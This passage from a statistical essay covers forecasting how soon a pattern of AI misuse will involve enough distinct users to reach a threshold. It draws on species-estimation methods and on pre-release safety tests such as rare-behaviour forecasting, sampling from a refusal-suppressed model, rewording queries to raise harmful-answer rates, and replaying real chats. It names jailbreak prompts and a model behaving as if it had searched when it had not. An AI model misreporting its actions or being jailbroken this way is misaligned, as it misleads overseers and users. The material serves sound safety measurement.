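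The errors on ASOS data look smaller than they should because Beraha and colleagues excluded every arm that did not reach its target while ASOS was running it, and any arm for which a method gave no finite date. At three times the pilot count, this removed 106 of the 144 arms. The exclusions probably explain why the sighting-count version's average error was slightly lower for tripling than for doubling, although tripling is harder to predict. The excluded arms include those where growth stalled, so forecasts that were months too early for those arms did not add to the measured error. For misuse, one of the main outcomes a company needs to predict is that the count never reaches the threshold.

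### From shoppers to misusers

A company may have seen only three users engage in a pattern of misuse when it wants to forecast how long it will take to see 50, nearly 17 times as many. The tests on real data went no further than three times the pilot count. The main example, which goes from 21 users to 50, is within that range, but its pilot is smaller than any in the public data. The smallest of those, from UCI, had 34 users, and Beraha and colleagues do not report errors in days for UCI.

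Small numbers would make the forecasts worse even if misusers behaved exactly like shoppers. Chance alone causes variation of about 19% when 29 users are expected, but only about 0.15% when 448,882 are expected, so the errors on ASOS data must come almost entirely from the models or from changes in behaviour. A forecast of misuse would have those errors plus the larger chance variation.

In their 2024 paper, Beraha and colleagues tested forecasts for more distant targets by simulating a million customers, a few of them far more active than the rest. They used data from a two-week pilot to calculate 95% ranges for the wait to reach each target. When the target was at most twice the pilot count and activity was not too concentrated, the ranges contained the true wait about 95% of the time or more. When the target was five times the pilot count, or activity was most concentrated, they contained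 it only 60% to 90% of the time. Both problems could easily arise together when a few heavy users are responsible for most of the misuse.

One likely reason is treating the estimated settings as exact, a mistake that also makes ranges for clinical trials too narrow. Beraha and colleagues warn of this in their 2025 paper and suggest allowing for uncertainty in the settings, or adjusting the ranges using past experiments. With only 21 users, allowing for that uncertainty is essential.

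Shopping experiments also have a version of the viral-post problem. Beraha and colleagues note that advertising campaigns can strongly affect participation and that they had no data on the campaigns. The problem is milder than with viral posts because a company knows when it advertises.

The stable beta-scaled process is therefore a reasonable choice if the company wants to forecast when a common pattern with hundreds of known users will have twice as many. When only a handful of users are known, the forecast depends mainly on the model's assumptions about people who have not yet appeared.

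### How the tail decides the date

The pilot in the main example lasts seven days and has about 21 users, of whom about nine are singletons. If users act independently at steady rates, the singletons show how fast new users are arriving at the end of the pilot. A user with rate λ is a singleton at time t with probability λt·e^(−λt), and such users make their first appearance at time t at a rate of λe^(−λt). The first expression is t times the second, so for any mixture of users

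expected singletons = t × (expected new users per day at time t).

Nine singletons after seven days therefore mean that about 1.3 new users are arriving per day. Two models that match both the number of users and the number of singletons have discovery curves with the same height and slope on day 7. After that, the curves can flatten at different speeds, depending on how many users each model places in the tail of the distribution, where rates are very low.

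Under a power law, the expected share of singletons equals α. The logarithmic curve with θ = 10 gives 20.8 users and 8.75 singletons on day 7, and a power law that matches both has α = 0.42. Its expected count reaches 50 after

7 × (50/20.8)^(1/0.42) ≈ 56 days,

compared with 147 days for the logarithmic curve.

A finite group can also produce the pilot's results. Suppose only 30 people will ever show the pattern. Two of them produce about 17 sightings a week each, and the other 28 have gamma-distributed rates averaging 1.3 a week. By day 7, this group gives about 21 users and nine singletons, from the same 70 sightings.

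| Days since launch | 30 potential misusers | Logarithmic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 14 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| 28 | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| 56 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 147 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
| 365 | 30 | 59 | 110 |

A second week of data would hardly help to choose between the models. They predict between five and seven new users that week, and chance alone can easily change the number by two or three. The number of users with exactly two sightings on day 7 doesn't help much more, since the models predict about five, four and three.

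The total of 70 sightings is some evidence against the pure power law, which would usually produce far more because it doesn't limit how active the heaviest users can be. A forecaster can cap the highest rates so that the expected total is 70. Matching the pilot then requires an α of about 0.22, and the expected number of distinct users reaches 50 on about day 87, still two months earlier than on the logarithmic curve.

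Even a forecaster who is certain of the pure power law can't estimate α well from 21 users. If nine are singletons, a 95% range for α is roughly 0.22 to 0.64. The expected count reaches 50 in about four weeks at the top of this range, but takes more than a year at the bottom.

The sexualised images that X users requested from Grok offer some evidence about which tail is realistic. Of the 839 users in that sample, 80% had one case, so the matching power law has an α of 0.8. It predicts about 11 users with at least 34 cases, so it can account for the nine heaviest users, which the logarithmic curve could not do. The power law predicts that monitoring twice as much use would have found 74% more users, and the logarithmic curve predicts 47% more.

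So the power law fits the most detailed public data on AI misuse much better. But those data cover a pattern of misuse with hundreds of users, on a website where people could see and copy each other's requests. We can infer little from them about a pattern that only a few dozen people may ever want to try.

### When the count can stop

In an unlimited model such as the stable beta-scaled process, there are always more users with still lower rates, so the expected count of distinct misusers eventually passes any number. Under the model, every threshold is therefore certain to be reached if the company waits long enough. Because this follows from assuming an unlimited number of potential misusers, data from a pilot can lengthen the forecast wait but cannot make it infinite.

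Treating the number of users as infinite is a simplification. Masoero and colleagues point out that the size of a genome limits the number of possible variants, but they ignore the limit because it is usually far larger than the number any study will find. In their 2024 paper on A/B tests, they likewise accept that every experiment has a maximum number of users, but say that it is hard to estimate and varies greatly between experiments.

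This argument is good when the limit is far above the target. A shop with millions of customers won't run out of them during a four-week experiment. But if only 30 people will ever show a pattern of misuse, a threshold of 50 will never be reached, and a forecast that ignores the limit will still give a date for reaching it.

Some models allow the number of potential misusers to be unknown but finite. Ghilotti and colleagues developed two models in which the total is random, and used them to estimate the number of plant species in Danish forests and of tree species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. For misuse, such a model would give a probability for each possible total, and therefore a probability that the count never reaches k. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) modifies the Indian buffet process so that the expected total levels off. If it levelled off at 30, the chance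 of ever finding 50 users would be about one in 2,000.

With a small pilot, these models would still depend heavily on the forecaster's prior assumption about the total. Calculating the forecast under several tails is more informative. Given 21 users on day 7, the chance of reaching 50 by day 90 is zero for the group of 30, about 20% for the logarithmic curve and about 97% for the pure power law. A forecaster who thought these three equally likely would report 39%, along with at least a one-in-three chance of never reaching 50. The company should also see the three separate figures, because the average doesn't show how far apart they are.

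Knowing about the misuse can help set the weights. Only a limited number of developers have a reason to copy a leading AI model through distillation, so a finite total makes sense if the company counts developers instead of accounts. Tens of millions of people have medical insurance and could think of faking an invoice, so a ceiling of 30 would be much harder to defend.

New customers can also raise a finite ceiling on the number of misusers. If the number of customers doubles with the same mix of people, a group of 30 potential misusers becomes about 60, and the count of observed misusers can pass 50. The date then depends on the company's growth, which the company can forecast far better than the tail.

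## Patterns that few or no users have shown so far

The main example had 21 known users, and the invoice case had three. For most patterns on a company's list, the pilot will contain at most two users. With so few, the company can learn almost nothing about how unevenly people produce sightings, so it has too little data to fit the models described so far. It can still calculate an upper bound on how common an unseen pattern is, and it can forecast how many of the patterns on its list will reach the threshold.

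### What zero sightings rule out

If a company runs a one-week pilot with a million users and none of them shows a certain pattern, it can say with 95% confidence that at most three in a million similar users would show the pattern in a week. If a share p of similar users would show it in a week, the chance that none of n users does is (1 − p)^n. That chance is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

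If the launch brings 30 million similar users, as many as 90 of them could show the pattern in the first week. So after a pilot with no sightings, the pattern could pass a threshold of 50 users within days of launch, or no user might ever show it.

If the number of users stays at a million, the pilot gives an earliest plausible date for reaching a target count. With independent users at steady rates, no later week brings more new users showing the pattern, on average, than the first, so the expected number is at most three a week. The expected count can't reach five until about 12 days after the pilot, or 50 until about 17 weeks after it. Setting a latest date requires outside information, such as rates measured before launch.

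Seeing the pattern from one or two users in the pilot improves the estimate only slightly. With one user, the upper limit rises to 4.7 per million and the lower limit, also at 95% confidence, is 0.05. With two users, the limits are 6.3 and 0.36, which still differ by a factor of nearly 18.

These limits apply to users whom the monitoring would flag. If the monitoring covers only 5% of conversations, the upper limit after a pilot that finds no cases is 60 per million for people who try the misuse once.

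The company should count users rather than conversations, because the formula assumes independent observations and one user's conversations aren't independent. If the million users had 20 million conversations, the same formula would give at most 0.15 sightings per million conversations. But suppose one user in a million misuses the model in this way and has 100 offending conversations a week. The true rate is then five per million conversations, 33 times the upper limit, yet the pilot still has a 37% chance of containing no such user. When each misuser produces about 100 sightings, the limit per conversation has to be 100 times higher, and the company doesn't know how many sightings to expect per misuser for a pattern nobody has shown.

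### The most common pattern still unseen

The limit of 3/n applies to one pattern chosen in advance. A company with a list of 200 patterns will probably want to know how common any of the unseen ones could be. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues study this question in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), for data that record only whether each type (here, a pattern) appears in each sample (here, a user).

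The simplest method is to divide the 5% risk of error among all M patterns on the list. The limit then becomes

ln(M/0.05)/n,

which is 8.3 per million for 200 patterns and a million users. Dividing the risk among only the patterns that are still unseen would give a lower figure, but Colombi and colleagues warn that this breaks the guarantee, because the data have already selected those patterns.

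A valid refinement gives less weight to patterns many users have shown, but it would barely help with misuse. In a pilot of a million users, a pattern shown by 1% of them would still count as 0.87 of a pattern, and most misuse is far rarer than that.

The company may also worry about patterns that nobody thought to list. Colombi and colleagues prove that the number of users alone can't give a useful limit in this case, but that combining it with the average number of patterns per user can. If the pilot averages one pattern per hundred users, their formula gives a limit of about 10 per million. That is only slightly higher than the limit for the list of 200, and lower than the limit the simple formula gives for lists of more than about 1,200 patterns.

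A company can also use these limits to decide how large a pilot should be. It chooses the smallest share of users that would matter and runs the pilot until the limit falls to that share. To be 95% confident of having seen at least one user for every listed pattern that at least one user in 100,000 would show, it needs about 830,000 users. To be equally confident of having seen at least five users per pattern, it needs about 1.7 million.

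Colombi and colleagues tested their stopping rules on simulated surveys in which errors assigned up to 0.5% of the records to species that did not exist. Their rules missed almost none of the species they were meant to find. A common rule in ecology is to stop when an estimated 99% of individuals belong to species already seen, and in one scenario it missed about a tenth of the species. Colombi and colleagues add that at an error rate of 1% or more, a survey following this common rule would never stop, because the errors would keep adding new rare species.

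The simulated errors never made an unseen species look seen. In misuse monitoring, a false alarm can do this to an unseen pattern, and the limit then no longer covers it. A reviewer should therefore confirm the first sighting of each pattern before the company treats it as seen.

### Treating patterns as the species

So far we have treated each user as a species and each sighting as a captured animal. The company can also treat each pattern as a species and each user as a sample. Suppose users in the million-user pilot have shown 28 of the 200 listed patterns.

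| Distinct users who have shown the pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 14 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

How many new patterns will the next million users show? Corbet asked Fisher the same question about his Malayan butterflies in the 1940s. After two years he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he wanted to know what two more years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, work through the answer that Good and Toulmin published in 1956, which is to add and subtract the entries in turn: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, for a total of 75 new species. For the company's table, the *Good–Toulmin estimator* gives

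14 − 6 + 4 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 10 new patterns.

To see why this works, take a pattern that averages λ users per million. The chance that it is absent from the first million and present in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). Writing out the second factor as a series gives

e^(−λ)(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …).

The terms are the chances of exactly one, two and three users in the first million, with alternating signs. Summing each chance over all patterns gives an expected number of patterns, and replacing the expected numbers with the observed ones gives the estimator. It needs no assumption about how popularity varies between patterns.

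This method also avoids the problem of heavy users, since someone with sixty conversations about fake invoices adds only one to that pattern's count. But the next sample has to consist of new users. If the same million people continue for another week, those who have already shown a pattern can't add to its count, and the forecast of how many users will show each pattern is too high.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) shows that when the second sample is no larger than the first, no method can have a worst-case mean squared error less than half that of the Good–Toulmin estimator. It also gives a formula for the estimator's uncertainty. When the two samples are the same size, the variance is roughly the number of patterns seen plus the number forecast, here 28 + 10. So the standard deviation is about six, and a 95% range for the number of new patterns runs from zero to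 about 22. The formula is for large samples, so it is only a rough guide for 28 patterns.

### Users who show several patterns

That range also assumes that each user shows at most one pattern. But someone who gets past a model's safeguards may try several, such as phishing, malware and fake documents.

Camerlenghi and colleagues allow each individual to have several features, but assume that having one feature doesn't affect the chance of having another. Eriksson drops this assumption. He treats each observation as a set of types, and the types within a set may depend on each other in any way, as long as the sets have a maximum size. One of his examples is an agency that monitors a terrorist group's phone calls, where treating the calls as independent is more reasonable than treating the callers as independent.

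The Good–Toulmin forecast remains correct on average, but its error can be much larger. Eriksson checks for this by counting the pairs of types that first appeared together in the same observation. If there are few such pairs compared with the number of types seen, the dependence has little effect.

Suppose one user was the first to show ten of the company's 28 patterns. Eriksson's formula counts each order separately, so those ten form 90 pairs. The variance could then rise from 38 to as much as about 128, and the standard deviation from six to about 11. Eriksson says that finding good prediction intervals for strongly dependent types is still an open problem, so the company should at least repeat the forecast without that user.

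### How many patterns will reach the threshold

A company waiting for five users needs to know how many patterns will have at least five. Deng, Daley and colleagues (2016) found in *Estimating the Number of Species to Attain Sufficient Representation* that this number can be calculated from the curve for patterns with at least one user. The curve's shape determines how many patterns have exactly one, two, three or four users, and subtracting these from the number with at least one leaves the number with five or more.

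Their simplest estimator uses only S₁, the number of patterns with at least one user, and S₂, the number with at least two. If g is the total number of users as a multiple of the pilot, the expected number of patterns with at least k users is

(S₁²/S₂) × [g/(g + (S₁ − S₂)/S₂)]^k.

In the example S₁ is 28 and S₂ is 14, so the formula becomes 56 × [g/(g + 1)]^k.

| Total users | Patterns with at least one user | Patterns with at least five users |
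|---|---|---|
| 1 million (pilot) | 28 | 2 |
| 2 million | 37 | 7 |
| 5 million | 47 | 23 |
| 10 million | 51 | 35 |

This can help the company decide how many analysts to hire, but it doesn't show whether fake invoices will be among the seven patterns that reach the threshold by two million users. The estimate of seven is also uncertain. Resampling the 28 patterns at random gives a 95% range of about two to 14.

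The formula amounts to assuming that there are 56 patterns in all, whose popularity follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter 1. Deng and colleagues add more terms when there are enough data, which makes the method much more flexible. In simulations with a million species whose frequencies followed power laws, the method's average error was about 6%, compared with 68% to 80% for the gamma-Poisson model. They also used a sample of 5 million "follows" from a Twitter dataset to predict how many users would have at least two followers. The prediction was about 3% too high for a sample five times as large and 10% too high for the full dataset, which was 17 times as large. These samples were far larger than a table of 28 patterns.

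Hao and Li (2020), in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, forecast how many types absent from the first sample will appear at least a given number of times in the next. Their extension of the Good–Toulmin formula predicts that five of the ten new patterns will have at least two users. For at least three users, it gives −6, which is impossible. Their full method reduces such errors by shrinking the weights on large counts, but no adjustment can recover information missing from the pilot.

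### Borrowing from other patterns

To make an estimate for one particular pattern, the company can use a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that patterns differ but come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all of them. *Poisson Hierarchical Indian Buffet Processes* (James, Lee and Pandey, 2025) develops such a model for microbes, in which samples from different parts of the body share information about how common each species is.

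For the table above, the common distribution is the gamma distribution with shape 1. A pattern with n users in the pilot should then gain on average

(1 + n)/2

more users from the next million. This is the rule that clinical trials use to estimate a hospital's recruitment rate, with patterns in place of hospitals. A pattern with two users gains 1.5 on average and has a 21% chance of reaching five.

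The model also implies that another 28 patterns exist that nobody has shown yet. If these are all among the 172 unseen patterns on the list, a listed pattern with no users has about a 6% chance of reaching five users by the time the company has had ten million. That figure is an average over all the unseen patterns, from fake invoices to nerve agents, so a company that knows anything about a particular one should adjust the figure for that pattern.

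If the number of users stays fixed over time, the forecast also depends on how often people repeat themselves, and the company can borrow this too. In the logarithmic curve θ ln(1 + Rt/θ), the ratio θ/R is the time at which half of all sightings come from users already seen, which was one day in the main example. The company shouldn't borrow θ itself, because θ is larger for more popular patterns even when people repeat themselves equally often.

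Suppose a pattern has two users after a week, and other patterns suggest a ratio of one day. The expected number of users then reaches five about 180 days after launch. This estimate depends heavily on which patterns are used to set the ratio. In the WildChat conversations, the jailbreak prompt Do Anything Now appeared an average of 4.4 times per user, and Narotica 18.5 times. If the patterns used to set the ratio had averaged 4.4 appearances per user after a week, the expected number would reach five about ten months after launch. With an average of 18.5, it would take about 15 years.

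Borrowing the ratio also leaves the pattern's popularity unknown. Even if one day is exactly right, with only two users a 95% range for θ runs from about 0.1 to 3.5. The expected count reaches five by 18 days after launch at the top of that range, and effectively never reaches it at the bottom.

A hierarchical model affects estimates most where there is least data, so its mistakes are hard to notice. It applies ratios from patterns with enough users to measure them reliably. Those patterns are by definition common, and people who seek help with weapons may behave very differently from people who write spam. The model also assumes that users of the same pattern act independently, so it would miss a jailbreak that is about to spread widely.

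Borrowing data from another product can mislead a forecast if the two products don't allow the same kinds of misuse. Colombi, Argiento and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas*, forecast how many new species will appear in two places, and how many will appear in both, using ants from two parks in Trieste as an example. They assume that both places have the same species in different proportions. That assumption could suit a company that offers one model through both an app and a programming interface, but it would be wrong for a pattern that needs image editing if only the app has that feature.

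### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Forecasts for the very near future are reliable. As with users, the number of patterns seen exactly once indicates how fast new ones are arriving. The example has 57 observations, counting each user once per pattern, and 14 patterns have only one user. The chance that the next observation is of a new pattern is therefore roughly 14/57, or 25%. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove a limit on the error of this estimate that holds however common or rare the patterns are, and cite a tighter one by Robbins. With 57 observations, Robbins's limit on the typical error is about 13 percentage points.

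Longer forecasts quickly become unstable. For x times as many further users as in the pilot, the Good–Toulmin formula is

xΦ₁ − x²Φ₂ + x³Φ₃ − …,

where Φⱼ is the number of patterns with exactly j users. If x is 2, the company's table gives −28 new patterns. If one more user had shown the most common pattern, so that it had seven users instead of six, the same formula would give 164. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that long forecasts need additional assumptions for this reason, and expect the choice of prior to matter much more for them. That applies to the stable beta-scaled process as well.

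Orlitsky and colleagues extend the forecast by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over many such points, which limits the effect of the large terms. They prove that this works for x up to a multiple of log n, where n is the number of observations, and that no method can work beyond that range for every possible population. To double the largest usable x, the company has to square the number of observations. The natural logarithm of n is about 4 for 57 observations and about 14 for a million.

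Requiring more users per pattern further reduces how far ahead the forecast can reach. Hao and Li show that for types that must appear at least μ times, the limit is proportional to (log n)/μ. With 57 observations and a threshold of five, that is less than one pilot's worth of new users. These results leave out constant factors, so they show how the limit changes but don't give its exact value.

Polyanskiy and Wu show in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) that, apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable worst-case mean squared error shrinks like n^(−2/(x+1)). To halve the typical error, a forecaster therefore needs about 4 times as much data when x is 1, 64 times when x is 5, and 1,000 times when x is 9.

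Real populations are usually easier to forecast than the worst case. Eriksson tested his method by using about 1,000 observations to make forecasts for about 5,000 more. Its 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time for seven of eight test populations, including surnames and the words of Hamlet, but only 78% of the time for a population of 5,000 equally common types. Intervals from Orlitsky and colleagues' method contained the true number between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the population.

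### Different populations that produce the same data

Collecting more data doesn't always help. Suppose a company records which users show a pattern in each of two weeks and finds 50 users in only one week and 25 in both. One explanation is that there are 100 potential misusers, each with a 50% chance of showing the pattern in a given week. On average, 25 of them would appear in both weeks, 50 in only one and 25 in neither.

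Another explanation is that there are 200 potential misusers. Forty of them have a 75% chance of showing the pattern each week, and the other 160 have a 12.5% chance. On average, these 200 users also produce 25 who show the pattern in both weeks and 50 who show it in only one, but they leave 125 unseen. If the threshold is 120 users, the count never reaches it under the first explanation but should reach it in the sixth week under this one.

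Ten times as many people in each group would multiply all the numbers by ten but still not distinguish between the explanations. A third week would give some evidence, because the first group should then produce about 12 new users and the second about 17, but other mixtures would fit the counts from all three weeks.

Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that in surveys that catch, mark and release animals, reasonable models can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes, even with very large samples. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, had already concluded that the data can't determine the population size without further conditions. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability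 in capture-recapture models*, added that the problem remains even if every animal's chance of being caught is above some minimum.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied that the data can determine the size once the analyst has chosen one of several commonly used families of distributions. They are right, and Link also accepted in his 2004 paper that choosing a family can solve the problem. But the data can't reliably show which family is correct. A forecaster who picks the gamma distribution will get a single estimate, with a standard error that doesn't account for the possibility that the gamma distribution is wrong.

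The data can still give a minimum for the population. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that without a chosen family, estimates of the undetected share converge to the highest lower limit that the data can support. In the two-week example, that limit corresponds to a population of 100. Chance variation aside, the company can expect to pass a threshold of 90 eventually if people keep behaving as they did in the pilot, but it can't rule out passing a threshold of 120.

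## What tests before launch can add

The forecasts so far all need data from users, but developers also test a model before they release it. Since 2025, researchers have published several ways to use such tests to estimate how often a model will do something rare once millions of people use it. These methods give rates per query or per message. None appears to count distinct users, so a forecaster who wants a waiting time has to account for them separately.

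### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour. If a tester sends a hundred queries and gets a hundred refusals, some of those queries may still produce the behaviour one time in fifty and others one time in a billion. The highest of these probabilities help predict what a much larger set of queries would contain.

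Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose Q(100) is one in 100 million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Increasing n tenfold has halved −ln Q(n), so the forecast is one in 100 for 10,000 queries and one in ten for 100,000. A forecaster can therefore use a test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong to predict a fairly reliable jailbreak among 100,000. In practice, the forecaster converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one, and extends the line.

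To test this on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because that takes a single pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

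The highest probability shows whether anything at all will get through, which is what a company needs when its threshold is one user. For a larger threshold, the number of successes matters more. Jones and colleagues come closer to this with *aggregate risk*, the chance that n queries with one answer each produce at least one example of the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Their forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

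All these forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary prompts and is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, perhaps because all the queries about a given substance came from one set of instructions and so were more alike than real prompts are.

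Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that the line fits it better. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared error by about two-thirds. The retraining makes the model's failures easier to forecast, but doesn't affect who will try to cause them.

### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Measuring a small elicitation probability directly takes a great many answers. If a query produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000, a tester who collects 500 answers has only a 5% chance of seeing even one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get a usable estimate from those 500 by collecting them from a different model. They change the original model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by

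(probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe version).

*Importance sampling* estimates how likely the original model is to give a harmful answer by using answers from the unsafe version. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives a hundred times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of an answer, and a harmless answer counts as zero. The average of these weights over all the answers is the estimate. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

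Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test can miss if it collects only one answer per query. They put 313 harmful queries to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each one once, using its most likely wording. When 10,000 answers per query were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

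The wording of a request matters just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the queries in 25 ways without trying to defeat any safeguard. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. A developer who tests only one phrasing could therefore misjudge users' chance of getting a harmful answer by a factor of millions.

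Estimates for 30% of the rewritten queries accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every query in the second group probably had a close paraphrase in the first. Real users will also ask about things the test didn't include.

This method needs access to the model's internals, which the developer has but most outsiders don't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, and reports tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. The tests looked for excessively long or repetitive answers rather than misuse, using artificial prompts generated from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities don't estimate how common the behaviour will be in deployment, because real users don't write such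 prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids artificial prompts by reusing what people wrote to the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The share of responses that show a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after launch.

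The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026, including those used to check the forecasts. The researchers fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the results. The table shows the categories closest to misuse, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Response | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
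|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

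Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as Deployment Simulation. This assumption gave the better forecast in nine of the 20 categories, and Deployment Simulation's average score was no better. But Deployment Simulation gave the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So it is most useful when the new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a company most needs a new forecast.

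Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how software tools responded. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. However, they studied only versions of GPT-5, and they caution against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden change in what a model can do.

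Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In a related analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The errors were much larger for behaviour linked to tool use, which WildChat's short, old conversations rarely involve. A few heavy users also wrote much of WildChat, so a rate estimated from it partly reflects their habits.

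### What the replay cannot see

OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million messages a day would produce 500 sightings a day. If each came from a different person, a pattern too rare for the test to measure could reach a threshold of 50 users within hours of launch.

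The main example, a pattern with ten sightings a day, is far below this limit. At 100 million messages a day, it occurs once in 10 million messages, so a replay of 700,000 would have a 93% chance of containing no cases. If it contained none, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 430 sightings a day. With the spread parameter θ at 10, the company could conclude only that the expected number of distinct users won't reach 50 before about the third day.

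The replayed data also leave out some of the users a misuse forecast needs to count. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone who plans to commit fraud may well choose a temporary chat.

OpenAI removed all account identifiers before the analysis, so these results don't show how many users were responsible for the misuse measured by each rate. Keeping the identifiers would protect privacy less and, with a random sample of messages, would add little. Suppose the company samples 700,000 messages from two weeks of traffic at 100 million a day, which is one message in 2,000. A user with sixty offending messages then has a 3% chance of appearing in the sample and almost no chance of appearing twice. Nearly every offending message in the sample would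 come from a different user, however concentrated the misuse was. To measure concentration, the company would have to sample users instead and replay all of each user's relevant conversations.

### From a rate per message to distinct users

If a conversation counts as a sighting only when the model complies, the expected number of sightings per day is

R = potential misusers × requests per person per day × share of requests the model complies with.

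If monitoring covers only part of the traffic or misses some cases at random, the forecaster reduces R in proportion. Tests based on elicitation probabilities help estimate only the last factor, the model's tendency to comply. A replay estimates the whole product per message, but for the previous model's users. If refused requests also count as sightings, the last factor drops out of the product, so the model's tendency to comply doesn't directly affect the wait.

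Even a perfect estimate of R leaves the wait open. The two deployments in the next table agree on every average in the formula.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Potential misusers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests per day | 100 | 100 |
| Share the model complies with | 10% | 10% |
| Sightings per 10 million messages | 1 | 1 |
| Requests per day from the four heaviest users | 0.4 | 96 |
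| Time until the expected count is 50 users | 5 days | 118 days |

In deployment A, everyone makes a request every ten days on average. In deployment B, four people make 24 requests a day each, and the other 996 each average one every eight months. Replaying randomly chosen messages would give the same expected rate for both, although the wait for enough distinct users is 23 times as long in B.

The formula also leaves out which users the model complies with. Suppose people make 20 requests a day for some pattern, with θ at 20 for the requests, and the model complies with half. If every request has the same 50% chance, the effect is the same as reading a random half of the conversations. R becomes ten a day, θ stays at 20, and the expected count reaches 50 in 22 days. If instead half the users have a jailbreak that always works and the model always refuses the rest, R is again ten a day,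 but θ falls to 10 because half the users can never produce a sighting, and the wait becomes 147 days. Wording had a large effect in the experiments by Angell and colleagues, so the real situation is likely to fall between these two cases.

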